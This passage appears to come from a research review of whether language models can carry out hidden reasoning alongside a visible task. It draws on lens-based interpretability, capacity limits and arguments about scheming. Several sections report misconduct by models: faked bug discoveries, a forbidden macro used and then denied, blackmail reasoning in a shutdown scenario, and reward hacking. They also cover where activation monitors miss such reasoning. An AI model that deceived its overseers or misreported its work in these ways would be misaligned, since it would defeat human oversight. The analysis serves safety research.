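The explicit instruction in all of these tests may have mattered less than it seems. Mentioning the target in the prompt without telling the model to do anything with it worked almost as well for the categories and the sums. When the prompt told the model not to think about the target, the target appeared in the J-space about as often as when it was just mentioned. The rate fell well below that only when the prompt described the target as irrelevant to the task. Models evidently represent material from the prompt that the visible task doesn't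 need, so finding such material in the activations doesn't show that a model has chosen to work on a side task.

It's also unclear whether Claude did the sum while copying or earlier, while reading the expression in the prompt. At each layer, attention at "ook" can fetch what the layer below held at the expression's position in the prompt, so nine and seven could appear in the right order at "ook" even if the model had only retrieved them. Replacing "nine" at the copied tokens and checking whether "seven" changed would help to distinguish the two, but the published copying experiments only involved reading activations.

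Either way, copying didn't seem to suffer. In a similar test with 40 concepts, the model reproduced the sentence perfectly on every trial.

### How much fits in the J-space

The researchers measured the capacity of the J-space by approximating each activation with more and more J-lens vectors, until another vector helped no more than a random direction. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Together, those vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. In roughly the first third of the network, the count was close to zero.

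A part of the representation that accounts for little of its variance can have a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the J-space part for that of another sport put the new sport among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so on 5%.

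Several of the 25 vectors may stand for aspects of one idea, so they don't amount to 25 separate thoughts. To count ideas more directly, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which words were among the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

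Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the research. They put human working memory at three or four items, and argue that the figure of 25 may be inflated because the lens represents ideas through output tokens. They also argue that the contents might be better understood as a single "state of mind".

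If one layer holds only one or two unrelated ideas, a visible task and a side task could together fill it. But the list experiment probably underestimates what a model can keep available. The task didn't require Claude to keep the earlier words in mind, and attention can retrieve a stored result later even if it isn't in the J-space at every token in between.

### Writing and reasoning without the J-space

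The researchers also tested what the model could do without most of this content. At every token, across a range of middle layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors. They left in the components for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply stop the model from writing its intended word.

Removing the vectors over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to near zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions, and Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally. It could classify the sentiment of a text, judge grammar, extract an answer from a passage and take the MMLU exam about as well as before, which suggests the procedure didn't just cause general damage to the network. However, its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets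 were much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Routine text might leave most of the J-space available for a side task, even if that space isn't empty. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but replacing it with "French" had no effect, and the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The same replacement did change the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. A side task might therefore displace material that the visible text doesn't need, with little effect on the text.

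By the same reasoning, a visible task that requires inference would compete with the side task. Summarizing and translating depend on the J-space, and much of the work people give language models is at least as demanding. Even in ordinary text, predicting some words depends on the J-space. When removing it changed a prediction, the model had typically needed something the passage only implied, such as the nationality of a botanist behind a plant's name. The model then wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

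On GSM8K maths problems, removing the J-space content did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. The researchers suggest that written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, a model that writes out its working on the visible task might have more room there for a second line of reasoning than one that answers immediately. Nobody has tested this with a side task.

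### Two silent tasks in competition

One experiment tests competition, but only between two silent tasks. While Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence, it had to concentrate either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and a sum. The researchers checked how often both tasks appeared among the lens's top ten words at the same token. As a control, they used readings from separate prompts that each contained only one of the tasks.

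| Silent tasks | Second task present where the first is | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a sum | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts appeared at the same token almost as often as they would if they were independent. The concept and the answer to the sum mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, citrus words appeared at "ook" and the answer, "seven", at the next word, "on".

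Adding the concept reduced the share of trials in which the answer appeared anywhere in the copied sentence from 95% to 72%. The loss for the concept was smaller. Using the formula for dual-task cost, the cost to the sum is

(95 − 72) / 95 = 24%

Dehaene and Naccache call this loss moderate and consider it a sign of limited capacity. Some of it could come from the longer instruction, because the experiment had no control prompt with an extra instruction that required no work. The measure also counts answers that appear in the lens, which the model never had to report or use. Still, a 24% loss on a two-step sum, when the only other tasks were holding a concept and copying a sentence, doesn't suggest much spare capacity.

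A model writing a program might do hidden reasoning about a side task at the easy tokens and use the J-space only for the program at the hard ones. Alternating like this would reduce interference between the tasks, but it wouldn't lengthen the chain of reasoning.

The model would also have to carry results from one token to the next. Another experiment shows that it can do this without writing them down. The researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read the message. When Claude had to name the thought in its reply, it wrote "lightning", a word it hadn't used before then. Across 100 concepts, it reported the planted thought about 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at relaying J-space content between positions. Disabling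 random heads didn't reduce it.

Most of those heads are in the first half of the middle layers, up to a depth of about 65 out of 100. In the three-step sum from the section on reasoning steps, the first intermediate result did not rank first until a depth of about 71. The comparison is rough, because that reading came from Opus 4.5 and the attention heads are from Sonnet 4.5. But if it holds, a model might carry a concept across tokens much more easily than the result of a calculation, because the result would appear above most of the heads that specialize in relaying it. This would agree with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that later tokens use little of what the upper half of Llama computes.

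### Computation outside the J-space

A model can be doing other computation even when the lens shows nothing unusual. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. It breaks the lines in roughly the right places, yet no numbers appear in the lens. Replacing any J-space values in the forties with values in the sixties doesn't move the line breaks either. Numbers appear only when the researchers ask for the count, or for something that depends on it, and the same replacement then changes the answer.

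The model can therefore do well-practised computation outside the J-space. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour could also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it often enough. For example, a trained habit of behaving better during tests might leave no traces there. Working out an unfamiliar plan seems more likely to leave traces, since the two-hop questions depended heavily on the J-space.

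The lens can also miss or obscure content that does pass through the J-space. It has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and an idea with no short name may not appear. The output is an unordered set of concepts, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, it doesn't show how the model has connected them. The researchers built an extension, the oracle lens, which trains another model to describe an activation in short phrases. For an email in the blackmail scenario, it produced "expose his affair and", which is more informative than a list of fragments. But it requires training two extra models, and on average its phrases explain only 31% of the variance in a rescaled version of the activations.

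The formula may also be poor at detecting plans. In principle, it counts effects on all later tokens, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the derivatives are largest where the source and target positions are the same, and at a few specific positions in the text. The average may therefore mostly reflect what a model is about to output, along with a few prominent concepts. If so, it could underestimate information that the model stores for much later, which a long-running side task would need.

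A related test suggests that models don't usually solve harder problems silently before they reason in writing. *MicroLens* (2026) examined 258 questions that a model had answered correctly, and looked for the final answer in the activations before the first token of written reasoning. When the model only had to retrieve facts, the Jacobian lens ranked the right answer first at some point in 92% of cases. When the model had to work out an ordering, the lens ranked the right answer first in only 5% of cases, less often than it did a plausible wrong answer. The lens might have missed an answer represented in some other form. The model could also write out its reasoning, so it had little need to solve the problem beforehand, and the result is better evidence about what models normally do than about what they could do.

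### Evidence from open models

Other researchers have confirmed the simplest part of these findings on models with public weights. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma was told either to think about a concept or not to think about it while repeating an unrelated sentence. Gemma represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it, but the effect was weaker than in Anthropic's earlier experiment with Claude.

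A second post, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, compared several model families. Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the sentence correctly whether or not they also had to think about a concept. In some models the concept faded before the final layers, as it does in Claude. In others it was strongest at the end, near where the model chooses its next word, but the models still didn't write it. The post found no silent concepts that faded before the final layers in any version of a third family, Tulu. The ability to keep a concept away from the output therefore seems to vary between models.

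These replications involve holding a concept and don't test whether the model can calculate with it. The same is true of an example in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applies the lens to three models, including some that run the same layers repeatedly. One model described a boot hitting "a sphere" and avoided the word "ball". In a middle layer, the lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. The unspoken word was part of the visible task, because the model had to know what to avoid.

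Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of Anthropic's results on an open model. But the finding most relevant to a second line of reasoning, that a model can do arithmetic silently while copying text, rests mainly on Anthropic's experiments with its own models.

### Deceptive words in misaligned models

Anthropic's researchers also used the lens on models trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave this model ordinary requests, such as writing a function to validate credit card numbers, and made it begin its reply with "I". At that token, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a comparison model without this training, it showed "code", "request" and "prompt".

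These words suggest that the model represented something like a deceptive intention as it began to reply. But they don't show any steps of reasoning, and the request gave the model no test to cheat on. The words were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had read documents about cheating but hadn't yet gone through the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat.

A second model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for all kinds of prompts, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the comparison model. This signal could be very useful to an auditor, but because it stays the same whatever the question, it looks more like a permanent association than a chain of thought.

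Readings from the blackmail scenario come closer to a sequence. As Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an executive's affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". When it read that the executive planned to shut it down, "threat" and "survival" appeared. Just before its reply, the list included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". But each group of words fits the text the model had just read, and the researchers didn't test whether changing an early state would alter the later ones. There was also no separate visible task, since the words concerned the emails the model was reading.

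The model also didn't act on those words, attempting blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. A concept held in activations can therefore affect whether a model misbehaves, even if no hidden chain of reasoning follows from it. But in most of the original runs, the model also mentioned this concept in its written reasoning, so it wasn't hidden.

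Deception may not require a second task. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. The hidden content concerned what the model was writing at that moment, so the model didn't need to keep two subjects separate.

Even a model's recognition that it is being tested can be hard to detect with the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens just before a test model's reply to predict whether the model would produce a marker linked to evaluation awareness. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a case with the marker scores higher than a case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's scoring method reached a median of 0.531 across four sets of prompts. A longer list of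 words raised the median to 0.717, but results ranged from 0.821 on ordinary user conversations to 0.516, no better than guessing, on the hardest set.

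## Whether a network can be trained to run several computations at once

Of the experiments so far, only the light fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 trained a model to do two separate tasks at once, and it failed to teach the model two short chains of calculation. Other researchers have trained networks to do this, usually to get more work out of each forward pass. Their results give a higher estimate of capacity than tests on ordinary models, because the training directly rewarded doing several tasks at once.

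### Several classifiers inside one network

Engineers can often delete 70–80% of the connections in a neural network without making it less accurate. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) reasoned that such a network might have room for three or four independent subnetworks. They gave an image classifier several unrelated images at once and trained a separate output to name the object in each. The design of the layers in between stayed the same, and the extra inputs and outputs added only 0.03% to the number of parameters.

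The network ran the computations side by side in largely separate sets of units. When the researchers changed one image and kept the others fixed, almost every internal value responded to only one of the images.

Each subnetwork became slightly less accurate as the number of subnetworks grew. The main results don't show this loss, because at test time the researchers fed the same image to every input and averaged the answers. With three subnetworks, the average scored 82.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network of the same size. Averaging worked best with two to four subnetworks.

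ResNet50 couldn't support even two independent subnetworks on ImageNet, a harder task with a much larger collection of photographs. It was more accurate than an ordinary network (77.5% against 76.1%) only when the two training images were often identical, so that the subnetworks could share computation. A version with twice as many filters, and so more capacity, depended less on this sharing. Spare capacity therefore depends on how hard the task is for a network of that size, so results from a small network on an easy task are weak evidence about a language model on a hard one.

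*Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) reports that an image network's score fell from 97.01% when it handled two image tasks at once to 93.09% when it handled eight.

### Forty sentences in one set of vectors

Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *DataMUX*, went much further with a transformer. Their method, data multiplexing, mixes several inputs into one, processes the mixture and separates the results. For N sentences, the vector at each token position is

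mixed = (1/N) × [ φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_N(x_N) ]

where x₁ is the vector for the token at that position in sentence 1, and so on. Each φ is a fixed random transformation that belongs to one place in the mixture. The word "red" in sentence 1 therefore points in a different direction from "red" in sentence 2. A 12-layer transformer with 768 dimensions processes the mixed vectors as if they were a single sentence. A learned module at the top then extracts a separate vector for each sentence, and a classifier labels it.

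The model failed to learn when the researchers trained it directly on the classification tasks, probably because the corrections for different sentences got mixed up. They first had to train it to recover the original words of each sentence from the mixture, which it did almost perfectly for up to 20 sentences at once.

With 40 sentences mixed together, the model in *DataMUX* lost only about 2 points of accuracy on judging whether a film review is positive, and it processed about 18 times as many sentences per second. The loss on harder tasks is less clear because the paper's figures conflict. The abstract reports a loss of under 4 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the results section reports a loss of 10–15% for MNLI and for finding names in a text. Accuracy also varied by about 10 points depending on a sentence's position in the mixture.

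The baseline was also fairly easy to match, since it was a plain transformer, apparently without the usual training on large amounts of text. A year later, some of the same researchers wrote in *MUX-PLMs* that methods of this kind didn't yet perform well enough.

Even so, this is the best evidence that one residual stream can carry many computations at the same position. The model had a lot of spare width. But all 40 computations were the same task, and each ended in a label, so none had to continue over many tokens while the others did something else. The researchers also supplied the transformations that kept the sentences apart, and a correct answer for every sentence during training. A model with a hidden second task would have to mix and separate the two tasks with its own layers.

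Two other studies test how much of this an existing language model can do without retraining. *RevMUX* (2024) keeps the main model fixed and adapts only how inputs enter it and outputs leave it. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, also left the model's weights unchanged and searched for two input vectors that would make it produce a given text. With those vectors, the model produced hundreds of correct tokens in a single forward pass over many positions. An unmodified model can evidently do far more in one pass than it normally does. However, each position produced its own token, and the search had already encoded the text in the two vectors, so the model was decoding the text rather than working out an answer.

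### Parallel streams of written text

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, trained language models to handle several streams of text at once. In each forward pass, the model can read a token from the user, write a token of its answer and write a token of private reasoning. Each stream can use all the text from earlier steps in every stream. In one example, a user describes mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, and the model interrupts with a warning while the user is still typing.

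Hardly any natural text has this form, so the researchers had other language models rewrite existing material into parallel streams. They removed examples in which an answer used information that the user hadn't yet given. They trained two small Qwen3 models on the remaining examples and, for comparison, copies of those models on the ordinary single-stream format. The table shows accuracy when the model solved a problem while still reading it.

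| Test | 1.7B, single stream | 1.7B, parallel | 4B, single stream | 4B, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.6% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 48.2% | 51.6% | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| LogicNLI (logical inference) | 61.6% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 51.7% | 53.5% | 75.1% | 74.7% |

The largest loss was about one point, and some scores rose. Delays fell by 17–47%, but the answers were also much shorter. On MATH500, for example, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote 742 tokens instead of 1,364, and its delay per token rose slightly.

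An experiment with a third stream shows the benefit of concurrency more clearly. One stream solved a LogicNLI problem while another checked the solution as it appeared. The larger model scored 65.6%, compared with 65.2% for a single-stream model that checked its work afterwards, and its delay was 41% shorter. Total output fell by only 11%, so most of the reduction in delay came from solving and checking at the same time.

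Su and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ten streams, eight of them for internal thinking. They gave it everyday situations in which the visible answer might leave out something important, such as a medical concern. In 44% of cases, the internal streams contained a relevant concern that the answer omitted, compared with 6% for the original model's written reasoning. The samples were small, with a margin of about 14 points on the 44%, and another language model judged the responses. But the result suggests that a model can learn from fewer than 4,000 example conversations to think about one thing while writing another.

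This is not evidence for the kind of hidden reasoning in question, because every stream writes its own tokens and so has advantages that a hidden line of reasoning would lack. Each token has its own position and residual stream, so the lines of thought don't have to share a vector. Each result can also return to the first layer as text, which removes the limit on serial depth. The streams also use additional computation, not spare computation inside a single token. Ten active streams need roughly ten times the arithmetic of one, and the pass takes little longer only because the hardware spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory.

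### How much noise a second task adds

Both tasks would share the residual stream, where a network represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction. A stream with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than d features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because the direction is random, so each square averages 1/d.

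Suppose that k features are active, all equally strong, and a later layer reads one of them. It gets the correct value, 1, plus a small overlap from each of the others. The overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and the total noise is about

noise ≈ √(k/d)

The table uses d = 8,192. It also shows how often a simple reader would be wrong if it checked a million inactive features and counted every reading above 0.5 as active.

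| Active features | Noise | False alarms per million inactive features |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.055 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.078 | almost none |
| 250 | 0.17 | about 2,100 |
| 500 | 0.25 | about 21,500 |

If the visible task used 25 features and a hidden task used another 25, the extra noise would be harmless, but doubling the number from 250 would multiply the errors by ten. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real model. The 25 or so vectors in the J-space explained at most 10% of an activation's variance, so if features of similar strength made up the rest, at least 250 would be active.

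The formula is only a rough guide. Training can produce directions that overlap less than random ones, and a network can filter out small errors as it computes. But related concepts often have similar directions, so their overlaps add up instead of cancelling. Two tasks about the same subject might therefore interfere more than two unrelated ones.

### Storing many circuits and running many at once

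*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how many new features a network can compute from the ones it already holds. The basic operation is AND, which switches a feature on only when two others are on. For example, "capital city" and "France" together might switch on "Paris".

Using a separate neuron to detect each pair of features would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random selection of features and set it to respond when at least two of them are active. Many neurons will be connected to both "capital city" and "France", and the average of their outputs is near 1 when both features are active. Otherwise the average is near 0, because only a few of those neurons will be responding to some other pair. This works only when few features are active, since otherwise most neurons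 would respond all the time.

With this method, a network of width d can imitate a circuit about d^1.5 features wide, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For d = 8,192, that would be about 740,000 features. Noise would otherwise build up from layer to layer, so the design adds an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. The network therefore needs twice as many layers as the circuit, and a hidden line of reasoning that needed this kind of correction would run out of layers sooner.

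Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems including these pairwise combinations, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. With 8,192 neurons, that limit is a few million if the unknown constant factor is close to one. The number of features a network can represent grows exponentially with n, so the ability to represent a feature is weak evidence of the ability to compute with it.

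Both results are about how many circuits a network can have available, not how many it can run at once. Adler and Shavit's limit applies even when only two input features are active, so that just one pair in the list is complete and one AND switches on. A network might store a million circuits in this way and run only a handful of them on any given token. This explains how a model can know a lot about chemistry while it writes a poem, but it doesn't show that the model can work on a chemistry problem at the same time.

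The number of features active at once also affects how large the network must be. In the design by Hänni and colleagues, the necessary width grows with the square of that number. Adler and Shavit's design needs an extra factor of about v × 2ᵛ for v active features, which is 8 for two features and about 840 million for 25. These requirements apply to particular designs, and a trained network may have found a more efficient one.

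Two lines of reasoning would probably still count as sparse activity. If each kept a few dozen features active, the total would be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions that Adler and Shavit think large models may use. But the sparsity assumption covers everything active at every layer, including the features the model needs for grammar and for keeping track of the text. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse. The proofs also describe how capacity grows with network size, but don't give the number of active features at which a particular model would fail. So they neither rule out two sustained lines of reasoning nor show that a real model has room for them.

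Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the ANDs of its input features in readable form, without being trained to compute them. A researcher could therefore find a combination of two facts in a model's activations even if the model never uses that combination.

### Keeping two tasks apart

Confusion between the tasks may be a bigger problem than noise. Suppose each task has 25 active features. The 50 features form 1,225 pairs, of which 300 belong to one task, 300 belong to the other, and 625 combine a feature from each. A real network computes only some of these pairs, but some of the mixed ones will have a meaning. For example, if the visible text is about France and the hidden task is about the capital of Peru, the features for "France" and "capital" could together switch on the circuit for "Paris" by mistake.

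Each successful method has a way to prevent this. Havasi and colleagues' classifiers use separate units, the random transformations in *DataMUX* give every sentence its own version of each feature, and the streams in *Multi-Stream LLMs* have separate positions. An ordinary language model would need some equivalent, such as different directions for "seven" in the visible task and "seven" in the hidden one.

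To run two computations at once, a network might also need a second copy of the relevant circuit. At a given layer and position, an addition circuit that reads one set of directions can't compute two different sums without mixing them up. The lack of a second copy could explain GPT-3.5's failure with two chains, though that experiment didn't test this.

A model that worked on the two tasks at different tokens, as Sonnet 4.5 mostly did with a concept and a sum, wouldn't need a second copy of its circuits, because the same circuits run at every token. It would still have to keep the two results separate when attention brings them together at a later token.

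## What training would have to supply

The networks in the previous section learned to run several computations at once because researchers had a correct answer for each one and rewarded the networks for getting each one right. Ordinary training scores a language model only on the text it writes, so a hidden second line of reasoning would have to develop as a side effect. An argument from 2018 gives a reason to think it wouldn't.

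### The speed argument

In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines searching for a program that has made good predictions and using it to make future ones. The search might find what he calls a daemon, a program with its own goals that predicts well only because good predictors survive. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals. Christiano points out that a smaller program could skip this reasoning and go "straight to the answer 'yes'". A search for the program that does the least computation should therefore find one without the hidden motive.

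One commenter replied that a program can have the wrong goals without any such reasoning. Evolution gave people a taste for certain foods and a wish for friends, rather than the goal of having as many descendants as possible, and in the environment of the time those desires had roughly the same effect. Christiano agreed, and limited his argument to programs that reason backwards from a distant goal to good behaviour in the present. His argument therefore covers scheming, but not a habit of behaving better when someone is watching.

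A deceptive program also loses time by checking whether training is over. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that selecting for speed still can't rule out deception. A collection of tasks could be so varied that the fastest program learns each solution on the spot instead of storing it. One such task is to classify an image using labelled examples that come with it. Although the program itself is fast, nothing makes it look for fast solutions, so it might learn a deceptive one for some task. The fastest program would then behave deceptively on that task.

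A commenter objected that pressure for speed should also remove the learning and leave only finished solutions. Hubinger answered that with enough different tasks, storing every solution is less efficient than learning them. A later commenter on Christiano's post called the argument "reasonably convincing". But the argument assumes that the learning goes wrong on some task, so it shows how a guarantee could fail, not how likely it is to fail.

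The speed argument also applies less directly to a transformer, which runs all its layers for every token, so leaving out hidden reasoning saves no time. Training can discourage hidden reasoning only if that reasoning takes up layers, neurons or room in the residual stream that the visible task could have used.

Carlsmith gives a rough estimate of the cost in *Scheming AIs*. He supposes that a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. He then assumes that a schemer needs at least ten steps to decide to do well in training, and that it can't begin the visible task until it has finished. The decision would use about

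10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation. A schemer might have a simpler goal than an honest model, which could save some parameters, but he puts this saving at no more than 0.0001% of them. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably costs more than the simpler goal saves, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a "step". Carlsmith's numbers allow ten steps per layer, so he must mean very small operations. In the three-step sum from the section on reasoning steps, one arithmetic step took about 8% of Claude Opus 4.5's depth. Ten steps of that size would take about 80% of the depth, which is more than the range of layers where Claude seems to do its reasoning. A decision to scheme could therefore need very little of the network's depth or more than is available, and nobody has measured which is closer.

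If the overhead of hidden reasoning really is about 0.1%, training might not remove it. Carlsmith says other influences, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh a difference this small.

The decision is also the part of scheming that takes the least reasoning. A model might store the conclusion that it should behave well, but it would have to keep checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police set traps and control much of the information that reaches you. Active sabotage takes still more reasoning. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretends to be loyal can do exactly what a loyal employee would do, but one who sabotages the project has to act differently.

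### Four things a hidden line would need

Even if training allows a small amount of hidden reasoning, something still has to produce it. A sustained second line of reasoning would need a cue to start, a way to keep its state across tokens, a way to avoid affecting the output until it matters, and a training signal that rewards it.

Ordinary training probably supplies the cue. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers compared a finished Claude model with the version that existed before its training as an assistant. Both read a message from someone whose pain was gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Partway through the message, the Jacobian lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the finished model, but only words about the text, such as "pain" and "now", in the earlier version. When the dose was a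 normal 1,000 mg, the finished model's words changed to "safe" and "safely". So the finished model assessed the situation before it reached the user's request, without being told to. A model could notice a test or a chance to escape in the same way.

Training also teaches models to keep information across tokens, at least when it helps predict later text. A prediction error at one token leads to corrections in the keys and values that earlier positions stored, so the model learns to store what will be useful. This is how Claude can have "rabbit" ready before it writes the line that ends in that word. A hidden plan would need the same kind of storage, but these corrections wouldn't help preserve it because the visible text wouldn't depend on it.

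Keeping content out of the text seems fairly easy for a model. The same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its preferences on questions such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food costs low. They then wrote the start of its reply themselves, choosing the option it liked less. Just after that option, the lens strongly showed the word "BUT". Claude still argued for the option in 88% of cases, and never argued for the one it preferred. The researchers describe this as an objection that the model doesn't voice. But holding back an objection during one reply is much simpler than holding back a plan and acting on it at the right moment.

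The training signal is the hardest thing to supply. Pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text) rewards the model for giving a high probability to the actual next token. Reinforcement learning rewards it for a good finished output. Neither rewards hidden reasoning that never affects the output, and training will push against hidden reasoning that makes performance on the visible task even slightly worse. Training does reward hidden reasoning that improves the output by leading the model to behave well. But it also rewards the model for behaving well without that reasoning, which is Christiano's shortcut, so nothing in training requires the model to keep the hidden reasoning.

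Training can usually use extra capacity for the visible task. Wei and colleagues found that newer models have fewer layers to skip, which would fit with training gradually putting idle computation to use, though other explanations are possible. Carlsmith adds a more speculative argument. If two equally intelligent people stacked bricks for a million years, one for the payment at the end and the other for love of the work, the second would probably become better at it, developing many small preferences and rules of thumb about bricks. A model whose machinery is all devoted to the rewarded task might have a similar advantage over a schemer, but Carlsmith doesn't give this argument much weight.

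Reasoning about the grader is an exception, because it can raise the reward directly. When Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and then wrote that it had used none, that statement could have earned a better score if the grader accepted it. Reinforcement learning with a grader that models can fool may therefore encourage silent reasoning about how to fool it. That reasoning would be deceptive, but it would be part of producing the current answer and wouldn't require the model to pursue a separate subject in the background.

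### How much practice silent reasoning takes

A reward for silent reasoning may not be enough either, because models seem to need a lot of practice to learn it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations between them, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The model also saw questions that combined facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with the answer but no working. The researchers then tested it on new combinations.

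They increased the number of training questions in large steps until the model got more than 80% of the new questions right. The table converts their results into numbers of questions. The last column is for models first trained on questions with fewer hops, and its counts leave out those easier questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Enough to learn the task | Enough after easier practice |
|---|---|---|---|
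| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Accuracy on new four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% to 100% when the training set grew from one million four-hop questions to two million. Training on easier questions first reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of 20, but mixing them in from the start didn't reduce it for four-hop questions. Pretraining text contains easy and hard reasoning in no particular order, so it probably resembles the mixture more than the ordered training.

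Most of the data requirement came from the variety of the questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the model learned four-hop questions from the same 20,000 examples that were enough for two hops. Some of the reasoning a schemer needs, such as going from "this looks like a test" to "be careful", uses the same few connections every time, so it might take little training. Inventing cover stories for different situations would be more like the version with 20 relations at every hop, so it might take more.

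The trained model looked up the people in order, with later hops in higher layers. The paper also proves a minimum number of layers L for k hops,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the numerical precision in bits, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about. For a network of this size (d = 768, H = 12) at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require even one full layer for four hops. The evidence that each hop takes extra depth comes from the experiments and not from this bound.

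Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether the skill transfers to people the model has only read separate facts about. They invented 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university, plus a friend and an enemy. Small models learned the separate facts about everyone, but the pretraining text combined facts for only one group, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend.

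The researchers then trained the models to answer two-hop questions about part of the first group. GPT-2 scored up to 76% on the rest of that group. It never scored above chance, which was 2%, on the second group in any of the nine text formats they tried, even though it recalled over 80% of the separate facts in some formats. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance for both groups, so training on two-hop questions didn't teach the model to answer three-hop ones.

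Even the 76% may partly reflect memory, because a text that gives the birthday of someone's friend already combines the two facts. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations about particular people, not a general method of combining facts. Texts that named the friend as well as the birthday didn't help on their own, and accuracy stayed at 2%. Seeing the intermediate step written out evidently didn't teach these models to do that step internally.

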